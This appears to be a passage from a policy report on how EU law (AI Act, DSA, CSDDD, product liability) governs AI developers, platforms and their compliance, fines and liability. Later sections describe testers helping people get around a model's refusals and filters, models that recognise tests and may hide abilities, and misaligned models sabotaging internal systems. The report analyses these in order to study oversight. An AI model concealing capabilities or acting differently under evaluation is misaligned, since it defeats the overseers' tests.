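The officer might decide to tell a regulator. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people from retaliation, such as dismissal, when they report breaches of the EU laws it covers. Those laws have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

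The AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025, about eight months before that protection began. Users can answer follow-up questions anonymously, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains. The AI Office has three months to tell them what it has done, or six in exceptional cases, so someone who reports a launch three weeks away may not hear back until long after it. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint tool for the public, which covers AI systems that only the AI Office supervises.

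The protection has two weaknesses for AI safety. First, it covers only reports of breaches, and a launch can be dangerous without clearly breaking the law. The officer in the hospital example would be better protected for reporting that the company had ignored its safety margin than for reporting that the model was frightening. The Code's example of a healthy culture is broader, because it covers information given to authorities about systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken a rule. But the Code is voluntary, so an officer who was fired would find it hard to win the job back in court by relying on that example.

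The directive's other weakness is that it works through the laws of the member states, while many of the people who test the most capable models work in the United States. A researcher fired in San Francisco probably could not rely on it.

Under the CSDDD, the Whistleblower Directive will cover breaches of the national due diligence laws once they apply in July 2029. People can also bring a "substantiated concern" to any national supervisory authority, which must protect their identity on request if disclosure would harm them. The authority must assess the concern and explain its conclusion. It can order interim measures where severe and irreparable harm is imminent, and this might be the officer's best chance of delaying the launch.

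Whistleblower protection is least certain under the DSA. The Commission opened a channel for DSA whistleblowers on 30 April 2024, according to the training company AI CERTs, but the channel does not protect the jobs of those who use it. The Whistleblower Directive already covers subjects such as consumer protection and privacy, so an employee who reported that a platform misused children's data would have a stronger claim to protection than one who reported a poor assessment of election risks.

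### How companies have set up these functions

Platforms have set up the compliance function that Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires, at least formally. KPMG reports that they have hired compliance officers and enlarged their "second line of defence", the staff who monitor the risks that operational teams take.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Between 88% and 96% of the audit opinions on each paragraph of Article 41 were positive, and all the negative ones concerned one unnamed platform. Auditors still found gaps elsewhere, such as missing approvals from the head of compliance and little evidence of that person's authority. They often had to examine a company's conduct in detail because it had no internal controls they could rely on.

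The lowest score was for the paragraph that requires the board to take an active part in risk decisions. It is much easier for a board to approve a policy once a year than to debate a launch, and Deloitte found that the yearly approval of risk policies was among the duties with the best results in the first round.

In X's first audit, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI Consulting found a process for approving risk strategies but too little evidence that the management body took an active part in decisions. X's compliance officer reported directly to the chief executive, yet the compliance function had struggled to assert its authority. That reporting line does little to help compliance staff when the chief executive is the one who wants a launch to go ahead.

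A year later, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty. The company may have improved, but it also changed auditors, as Albert describes, so the two results are hard to compare.

Outsiders know much less about AI developers. A signatory describes its internal roles in its Framework, but the public may see only a summary or nothing. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers responsibilities, resources and risk culture, but it was written for a hypothetical developer. No public set of audits shows whether risk officers at real developers have ever changed a release.

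### One function for all three laws

A company could put one person in charge of compliance with all three laws. It would have to follow the DSA's rules on that person's independence and removal, which are the strictest, and extend the role to cover AI models and suppliers. Some companies already need to combine similar roles, because Article 28 of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest digital "gatekeepers", requires a compliance function nearly identical to the DSA's. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* reproduces the article.

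Under the Code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors systemic risk is part of top management, while the DSA's head of compliance reports to top management. The company could keep both posts, but the head of compliance would still need direct access to the board rather than reporting only through the chief risk officer. Internal audit should also stay separate, because people who carry out a risk assessment are badly placed to judge whether it was adequate.

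The three laws may apply to different companies within a group. For example, the provider of X is a subsidiary in Dublin. A compliance officer there could have good access to the Irish board but no influence over a model that its US parent develops and releases. A single compliance function for all three laws would work only if its head could also reach the parent's board, which makes those decisions.

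Covering all three laws would also require several kinds of expertise. Someone who can judge a test of hacking ability may know nothing about wages in Nairobi, and a lawyer who knows the DSA well may be unable to assess either. The most workable arrangement is probably one head of compliance and one board committee, with separate specialist teams beneath them. The head could then notice, for instance, that a new safety filter will require hundreds of annotators to look at violent images, and raise this before the company signs the contract.

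## Regulators' fines and victims' lawsuits

The prospect of a fine or a lawsuit might deter a company from a dangerous launch even when its compliance officer cannot stop it. Regulators can fine a company that breaks any of the three laws. Victims have fewer options, because only the DSA expressly lets people claim compensation for breaches. Lawmakers removed a similar EU-wide right from the CSDDD in 2026.

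### Maximum fines and powers to investigate

| | CSDDD | AI Act (general-purpose models) | DSA (very large platforms and search engines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| **Who imposes it** | National authority or court | Commission | Commission |
| **Powers to investigate** | Information requests, inspections | Requests for documents, tests of the model, access to source code | Information requests, interviews, inspections |
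| **Other orders** | Stop the breach, remedy the harm, interim measures | Reduce the risk, restrict or withdraw the model | Interim measures, periodic penalties |

A company fined the maximum under all three laws would lose 12% of its yearly turnover, or €6 billion if its turnover were €50 billion. No regulator has imposed fines close to that amount. The €15 million alternative in the AI Act matters only to developers with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it.

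The 2026 amendments lowered the CSDDD's maximum fine to 3% of turnover, a limit every member state must use. Noerr's *CSDDD* (2026) explains that the 2024 text required member states to set the maximum at 5% or more. For a company with €1.5 billion in turnover, the maximum has therefore fallen from at least €75 million to €45 million. National authorities may still differ in how close to the limit they go.

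Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024) requires an authority setting a fine to consider factors including how severe the harm was, what the company spent on preventing it, and how much money the company made or saved by breaking the rules. Considering the company's gain should keep a fine from being cheaper than compliance, provided the authority can work out the saving.

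A due diligence authority can also order a company to remedy harm, so some victims might receive compensation without going to court. If the authority rejects a complaint or does nothing, a complainant with a legitimate interest can ask a court or similar body to review the authority's conduct. The AI Act lets anyone complain to the AI Office about some AI systems but gives complainants no express right to such a review.

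### The first DSA fines

The Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to X's blue checkmarks as a deceptive design that could expose users to scams. The decision also covered X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not its assessment of systemic risks. X has challenged the fine before the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X. By then the Commission had accepted X's proposals for fixing the problems, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

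The next two fines did concern systemic risk. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because it had not properly identified, analysed and assessed the risk from illegal products, as RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026) reports. In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing both to assess and to reduce that risk. AliExpress called the amount disproportionate in a statement to Corder for *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026), and DW reports that the company plans to appeal.

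These fines count against Griffin and Fornasari's prediction that regulators would mostly check whether companies followed procedure. The Commission judged the quality of the companies' analysis, and Temu now has to change its own. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes a plan under which Temu will measure whether its countermeasures work and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. However, the risk from illegal products is easier to assess than damage to civic discourse, for which a regulator has no test comparable to buying a toy and checking it for toxic chemicals.

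A case against Meta is a little closer to the disputes about AI. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements, including ones in which AI-generated public figures recommend investments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission secured binding commitments from Meta the same day on a separate matter, the tools for reporting content and challenging moderation decisions.

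It is harder to say whether the fines are large enough to deter anyone. Startmag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine* calls the AliExpress penalty negligible beside the 2025 revenue of its parent company, Alibaba. The penalty was about 0.45% of that €122 billion. But AliExpress earns only part of that revenue, and a better comparison would be with the amount it saved by checking sellers less carefully, which is not public. The company also faces periodic penalties if it fails to carry out the Commission's decision, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

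### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office is at a much earlier stage. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal letters, titled "Simple request for information", in which it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Stan notes that refusing an information request is itself an offence. The maximum fine for refusal is the same 3% or €15 million, compared with 1% under the DSA.

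The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The unit using these new powers had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They could read the Model Reports of a few leading developers closely, but could hardly repeat the main tests for tens of models without outside help.

Regulators also depend on others to tell them what has gone wrong. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of a serious laboratory incident in July from a company's blog post. Besides its complaint and whistleblower tools, the AI Office now has a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. These businesses may be the most useful informants, because they test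 the models daily and lose money when the documentation is wrong.

### What Omnibus I left of Article 29

Article 29 of the CSDDD originally gave victims an EU-wide ground for suing. A company would have been liable if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end harm as the directive required, and this failure damaged someone the relevant right was meant to protect. It would not have been liable for damage caused only by its business partners.

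Omnibus I deleted this ground of liability and two rules that supported it. The first would have let victims authorise a trade union or campaign group to sue for them. The second would have made courts in the EU apply the new liability rules even where foreign law otherwise governed the claim. This second rule mattered most to people outside the EU, because those courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. A data annotator harmed in Nairobi who sued in Paris would therefore usually have to rely on Kenyan law.

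Member states may still create all three rules themselves. If national law does make a company liable for failing in its due diligence, several parts of Article 29 continue to help the victim:

- The victim has a right to full compensation, but not to punitive damages on top.
- The time limit for suing must be at least five years, and it starts only once the breach has ended and the victim knows, or should know, about the breach, the harm and who was responsible.
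- Courts must be able to order the company to hand over evidence, including confidential evidence, if the victim has already made the claim plausible.
- Costs must not be prohibitive, and victims must be able to seek an order that stops the breach.
- A company that caused the damage together with a subsidiary or business partner is liable for the whole amount, subject to national rules on how the two divide it.

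These rules make an existing claim easier to win, but they do not create one. Victims therefore cannot use the right to full compensation in a country whose courts do not treat a due diligence failure as a ground for damages. The five-year minimum applies to actions "under this Directive", although the directive no longer creates any. Presumably it covers national claims based on due diligence failures, but a defendant could dispute this.

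Noerr points out that the amended directive provides for a later review of whether the EU should have common liability rules after all.

### Compensation under other EU laws

Article 54 of the DSA gives users of an online service the right to seek compensation for damage they suffer because the provider broke the DSA. National law governs most details, such as how to calculate the damage.

The AI Act contains no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault led to an AI system's harmful output, and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Victims would still have had to prove fault, so the directive would not have given them an automatic right to damages. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect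 of agreement.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, goes further in one respect, because victims do not have to prove fault. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own, so a job applicant rejected by biased software cannot claim compensation under the directive for the rejection alone.

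Consumer groups can also bring collective actions under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which covers breaches of the DSA, the AI Act and the product liability rules, but not the CSDDD. A group could therefore sue on behalf of thousands of chatbot users, while workers at a supplier would have to use a national procedure to sue collectively.

### A wrong dose from a chatbot

Suppose that in 2030 a woman in Ireland asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller she can take with her other medicine. It gives a dose five times too high, she takes it, and her kidneys are permanently damaged. The company that made both the chatbot and the underlying model is subject to all three laws, and its own tests had revealed similar errors.

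| Route | Fault | What she has to prove | Causation | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National law based on the CSDDD** | Usually required | A failure in due diligence that national law treats as a ground for damages | That proper due diligence would have prevented the injury | The company, and possibly a partner that shared in causing the harm |
| **DSA, Article 54** | Depends on national law | A breach of the DSA | That the breach led to the injury | The provider of the chatbot |
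| **National law based on the AI Act** | Usually required | A breach of the Act, as evidence of carelessness | That more careful conduct would have prevented the injury | The provider of the model or system |
| **Product liability** | Not required | That the software was defective | That the defect caused the injury, with help from presumptions | The maker of the chatbot, and the maker of a defective model inside it |

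On the first route, unless her life was in danger, the claimant would have to show, among other things, that the company could have foreseen the harm, because the CSDDD's annex omits adults' general health. The company's test results would help her show this. She would also benefit from the five-year time limit, since Irish law normally allows only two years for personal injury claims.

She qualifies as a user of the service under the DSA, but she would have difficulty proving causation. Even if the company's yearly risk assessment didn't cover medical advice, she would have to show that a better assessment would have led to a safeguard that caught this answer. The company could also argue that Articles 34 and 35 protect society in general and give no rights to individuals.

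A Commission decision against the company would make her case easier, because Article 82 of the DSA forbids national courts to contradict it. Someone injured by an unsafe toy from AliExpress could likewise use the July decision as proof of a breach, unless AliExpress gets it annulled. They would still have to connect the breach to that toy.

Product liability looks like her best route. If the case is too technically complex for her to prove the defect or its effects, the court can presume them once she shows they are likely. It can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence after a court order. A company can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this one had found the defect in its own tests.

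The company's strongest defence would be that the chatbot gave her information, and information is not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

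She could answer that a human author wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas here the software itself produced the wrong dose. That seems the better view, since the new directive covers software to address this kind of harm. But the directive excludes the content of digital files from its definition of a product, so the courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as software or as content.

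If a start-up had built the chatbot on another company's model, she could sue the start-up as the maker of the finished product. She could also sue the model's developer if the model was a defective component. The second claim helps when the start-up has no money, a problem that none of the other routes addresses as directly.

### Private cases so far

Some private claims under the DSA have succeeded, mostly over specific rules. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had wrongly restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without properly explaining why. In October 2025 the same court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed that does not rely on profiling, after the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued. Meta's app had kept switching users back to its own selection. The court threatened a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance,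 up to €5 million.

Both claimants asked a court to enforce a fairly precise duty, and neither had to prove that a poor risk assessment had injured anyone. When the rules are clear, a lawsuit can be quicker than regulatory action. The Meta case took months, while the Commission investigated X for two years before fining it.

Large claims for damages are less advanced. In February 2025 the Dutch foundation SOMI brought collective actions against TikTok and X in Berlin, seeking compensation for German users under several EU laws, including the DSA. If SOMI wins, the platforms could owe more than some of the Commission's fines, since even €500 for each of a million users would total €500 million.

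### Do lawsuits add anything to fines?

Fines go to public budgets, so the woman with damaged kidneys gains nothing from one. That alone is a good reason to let her sue. Private claims might also make up for the regulators' limits. A 36-person unit has to choose its cases, and the Commission has to consider foreign governments when it chooses, whereas an injured user has no trade relations to protect. The US government's support for X does not bind a judge in Luxembourg, but it may make officials hesitate before they open the next case.

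Lawsuits can also add to deterrence. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs €40 million and would prevent injuries to 500 people, each entitled to €200,000 in compensation. Without it, the company pays €10 million if one victim in ten sues and wins, and a 30% chance of a €120 million fine adds an expected €36 million. Neither amount alone exceeds the cost of the safeguard, but together they come to €46 million, so the company saves money by installing it. With other numbers, the fine alone would be enough, so the example supports lawsuits mainly where regulators are unlikely to act.

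One objection is that lawsuits punish companies for looking for defects. The company's tests for dosage errors are the evidence a claimant would want, so a lawyer might advise the next company not to run any, or not to write down the results. This is a serious problem for claims that depend on fault, but less so under product liability, where ignorance is no defence if other experts could have found the defect. Regulators can also discourage deliberate ignorance by fining companies that fail to assess the risk.

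Business groups also worry that courts in the 27 member states will interpret the same duty differently. Removing the EU-wide liability rule from the CSDDD made this worse. A company now has to follow 27 national rules on whether it can be sued at all, and an injured person's chances depend on which country's law applies. The change cannot be defended as simplification, though it does protect companies in countries that decide against liability.

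A third objection, harder to answer, is that courts compensate people who can show that they were injured and by whom. Many of the harms these laws cover, such as a slow loss of trust in elections, have no victim with a large enough loss to sue over. For those harms, complaints to a regulator are more promising than claims for damages. The Dutch regulator ACM said after the AliExpress decision that users' reports remain important (ACM's *European Commission imposes fine of 550 million euros on AliExpress*).

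### Two fines for the same conduct

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The ban covers companies and applies to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal, which fines of up to 3% or 6% of turnover surely are. A company that pays both a fine and damages has not been punished twice, because damages compensate for a loss.

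In *bpost* (2022), a case about a Belgian postal company, the Court of Justice explained how to apply the ban when two authorities enforce different laws. The first question is whether the facts are identical, whatever each law calls the offence. If they are, a second set of proceedings is allowed only under certain conditions:

- The two laws pursue different legitimate aims.
- Clear rules let the company predict that both may apply.
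- The authorities coordinate their work and act close together in time.
- The penalties together are no heavier than the seriousness of the conduct requires.

When a chatbot breaks both the AI Act and the DSA, the Commission enforces both laws and can coordinate its own enforcement. Under Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, authorities should already take earlier fines into account. The risk of uncoordinated fines grows in 2029, when a national authority could fine the same company under the CSDDD. The directive creates a network for due diligence authorities to coordinate with one another, but no procedure for coordinating a fine with the AI Office. The national authority could still reduce its own fine, since Article 27 of the directive allows it to consider mitigating factors beyond those listed.

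In Volkswagen's diesel scandal, Italy's competition authority fined the group €5 million in 2016, and German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. The German fine became final first. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that, if the facts were the same, the Italian fine could stand only under conditions like those in *bpost*, and it saw no sign that the two authorities had coordinated. A due diligence authority that ignored a pending case in Brussels could lose its fine in the same way.

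The condition about different aims also creates a risk for companies that argue the AI Act displaces the CSDDD under Article 1(3). They have to say that the two laws pursue the same objectives, and if they lose because the objectives differ, the authorities can use that finding to help justify a second fine.

Temu may raise the question sooner, under the Digital Services Act alone. The Commission fined Temu for a poor risk assessment and six months later, in November 2026, preliminarily found that it had also failed to take adequate measures against illegal products (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). AliExpress had received one fine for both failures. Temu could argue that the Commission has split one offence in two, and the Commission could not reply that it was enforcing two laws with different aims.

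The Commission's better reply is that the facts differ, since a company can write an inadequate report without leaving dangerous toys on sale, and vice versa. That is probably right, but the two failures are closely linked in practice because a company that has not noticed a risk is unlikely to reduce it. If the Commission fines Temu again, it could defend the second fine more easily by explaining which part of the harm the first fine of €200 million already covered.

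## The case for regulating the AI model

Fines and damages come after the harm, which is too late if someone has used a model to start a pandemic. The strongest argument for regulating the model itself is that developers and regulators can find this kind of danger in a particular model and deal with it before release.

### Why start with the model

A chatbot's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen depends mostly on the model behind it. Two models from the same company can differ completely in this ability, and it is almost impossible to predict from the company's size, profits and suppliers. A model may also be built into thousands of products that all inherit its abilities. If the developer deals with a dangerous ability once, the makers of those products don't each have to.

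Developers can test for such an ability before anyone outside the company has access to the model, whereas due diligence on a supplier often finds abuse that has already begun. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent tests before release would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% thought such tests technically feasible. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, but few proposals in AI policy have this much expert support.

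A developer can also decide in advance what it will do about each result. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group, argues that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will take. A limit the company wrote down beforehand is also harder to bend when a competitor has just released something better.

Finally, regulating the model gives the regulator something definite to inspect, restrict or withdraw. The regulator can check fairly easily whether a company has withdrawn a model, but would have much more difficulty checking whether the company has become more careful.

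Withdrawing a model works badly when anyone can download its weights, because people keep their copies. Controlling the risks of such models therefore depends almost entirely on the decision made before release.

### How the Code reaches a release decision

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two levels of testing. The developer runs quick tests, which may be automated, at trigger points it chose beforehand, such as a certain amount of training. It must also complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

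The full assessment must show what the model can do when skilled people try to draw out its abilities. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and they need suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not appoint any.

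For each of the four dangers that every signatory must assess, the developer defines measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached. The developer describes the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

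The developer must then justify this decision in detail in the Model Report and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so AI Office staff can read some of the model's outputs rather than having to rely on the developer's summary.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", but it does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has submitted an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. A developer that misjudges a model could therefore release it before any official has read the full results.

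### A biological weapons test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is often called "uplift".

Suppose a developer recruits 200 people with no training in biology for a harmless simulation. Half can use the internet, and the other half can also use a version of the model without safeguards. Eight people in the first group succeed and 31 in the second, an uplift of 23 percentage points. Under the developer's Framework, a model with an uplift of 15 points or more may be released only with safeguards that bring the uplift below 15 points.

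The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter. It then repeats the test with 100 new people, who have experts helping them get around the safeguards. Twelve succeed, so the uplift is now 4 points. With groups this small, the true figure could be as high as about 12 points, still under the limit. The developer decides that the risk is acceptable, explains why in the Model Report, and offers the model through its own servers.

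If the developer published the weights instead, users could train the safeguards away, and the relevant uplift would be 23 points. The decision could also fail later if someone found an easier way around the filter. The developer would then have to reassess the model and either strengthen its safeguards, restrict it or withdraw it.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that evaluations have mostly examined the standard public version of a model and paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes. If this developer gave vetted biologists a version without the filter, the 4-point result would provide no evidence about that version.

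Developers also use different methods and baselines. If the first group had worked without the internet, perhaps only two people would have succeeded, and the same unfiltered model would have had an uplift of 29 points. A 15-point limit therefore means little unless the regulator knows what the developer compared the model with. Common baselines would be an easy improvement, and the AI Office is well placed to ask for them.

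The developer also chose the 15-point limit. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies do not have to disclose choices such as what counts as safe or when to stop testing. This objection is too strong for companies that signed the Code, because they must justify their criteria and show the AI Office their key decisions on request. But the public may never learn why the developer set the limit at 15 points rather than 5.

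### Computing power as a proxy

Few models need a test with 200 volunteers, so the law needs a simple way to identify those that do. The AI Act presumes that a model is highly capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate computing power before they build a model, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a high threshold spares most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford training on that scale.

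The main objection is that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do. A statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, strengthened this objection on 4 December 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. A developer might therefore keep producing frontier models without ever using more than 10^26 operations to train one.

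Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Vladimir Nesov points out in a forum comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the strongest models could be among the exceptions.

These figures are a stronger argument against American law than against the AI Act. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOPs, ten times the EU's, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers. Anthropic's disclosure weakens his claim about leading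 models but not his claim about the burden on smaller developers.

The EU's lower threshold may only delay the point at which capable models fall below it, though. If the computing power needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways to get a capable model with less training compute, such as training it on a stronger model's outputs or letting it compute for longer before it answers. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

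Supporters can reply that the computing-power threshold only creates a presumption, since the Commission can also designate models below it and can change the threshold. This is a good answer for a popular model that anyone can try, but a weaker one for a model that few outsiders have used, because the Commission has to hear about a model before it can designate it.

Changing the threshold also involves a trade-off, because a lower number would bring in more models well behind the frontier, while a higher one would miss more efficient models. *The California Report* concludes that computing power works best as a first filter, if lawmakers use it at all, and *Beyond Training* (2026) calls it a useful "pre-screen". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that experts use capability tests to set the threshold and revise it regularly. The Commission could do much the same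 with its scientific panel.

The rest of the case for model-level duties holds even if the threshold is bad. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is also sceptical of limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, as 机器之心 reports. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan wants to add measurements of finished models, with outside evaluators working inside the companies, so much of the proposal still involves testing models, but with better measures.

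### Tools and combinations of models

A model that cannot break into a network on its own may be able to once a customer gives it hacking software and lets it work for a week. *Beyond Training* argues that some capabilities arise from how people use a model rather than how the developer trained it. For a similar reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes whole AI systems as well as models in its definition of frontier AI.

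The Code deals with part of this problem. Testers must give the model tools like those its users are expected to have, and tools the developer adds later can trigger a new assessment. The Code also lists interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of risk.

Combinations of products from different companies are harder to test. For example, one company's chatbot might give excellent laboratory advice and another's specialised biology model might design proteins, but neither can do both. Each might pass a test on its own, even though someone with both could do far more. The chatbot's developer can test the pair if it knows about the biology model, but not if that model comes out six months later. The biology model's provider may have no duty to test anything, because the AI Act may not cover it.

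The Code requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This gives them a chance to catch new combinations, although many could appear between updates.

Models are also becoming harder to test as they improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Some models seem to recognise tests. According to 机器之心, Fable 5.2 showed the least misaligned behaviour of four recent Claude models in Anthropic's automated audit, but also the most awareness that it was being tested. That awareness makes its good result harder to trust. Under the Code, testers are to minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities, but nobody has a method that rules this out.

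Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss. Signatories must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type. The Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But monitoring helps prevent a catastrophe only if a near miss comes first. A wide safety margin before release protects better, though it will sometimes keep a harmless model off the market.

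### Product safety and company processes

The AI Act takes much of its design from EU product safety law, which requires makers to check a product before selling it, keep records, watch for problems and withdraw the product if it proves dangerous. The Act applies this approach most directly to AI in physical products, such as the software in robot-assisted surgery, which the European Commission gives as an example of a high-risk use. Regulators have decades of experience with this kind of law, and it doesn't require them to judge everything a company does.

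Testing an advanced AI model is still partly research, whereas most products can be tested with a settled method, as toys are for toxic chemicals. A model's test results depend on the testers' skill, time and computing power, so a weak team can make a dangerous model look safe.

The Code's duties on models already extend to how the company is run. Signatories must have qualified testing teams with enough resources and assign responsibility for risk from the board down. They must also check at least once a year whether they are following their own Framework.

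Model-level law can therefore impose substantial organisational duties on a company, but only if the company has a model that qualifies, and only for the risks that come from that model.

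## The case for regulating the company that develops it

A developer can endanger the public without releasing a dangerous model. It might discover a much better way to train models and guard the method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan use this example to argue that laws on the gravest AI risks should apply to large developers as companies. They would keep some rules on models and their uses, but within a regime that covers all of a developer's risky activities.

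### Risks outside any one model

The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on, but a training method is neither of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan's other examples are just as hard to link to a model. A developer might fail to vet new staff, one of whom then sabotages its safety systems, or its managers might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. The Code of Practice deals with some of this, but only for companies that sign it.

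Several models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might remove all dangerous biological data from its most capable model but leave it in a much weaker one. Tests of each model could look reassuring even though someone with access to both could do serious harm. If two companies own one model each, neither may know about the danger, but it is fair to expect a company that owns both to check. It is also fair to expect this of a developer that runs hundreds of small models as a coordinated system, even if each model costs too little to train to meet the threshold in a law about models.

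Failures can also spread inside a company. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. If the developer uses such a model to help build its successors or watch for intruders, the damage may appear in systems that nobody would examine when testing the original model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial firms as firms because a bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve each drug separately, by contrast, because a maker's later actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory. The comparison with banks works well for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, but less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer has as little control over that model as a drug maker has over medicine it has shipped.

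A company's incentives also matter, and testing its model cannot show whether its managers will act on the result. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

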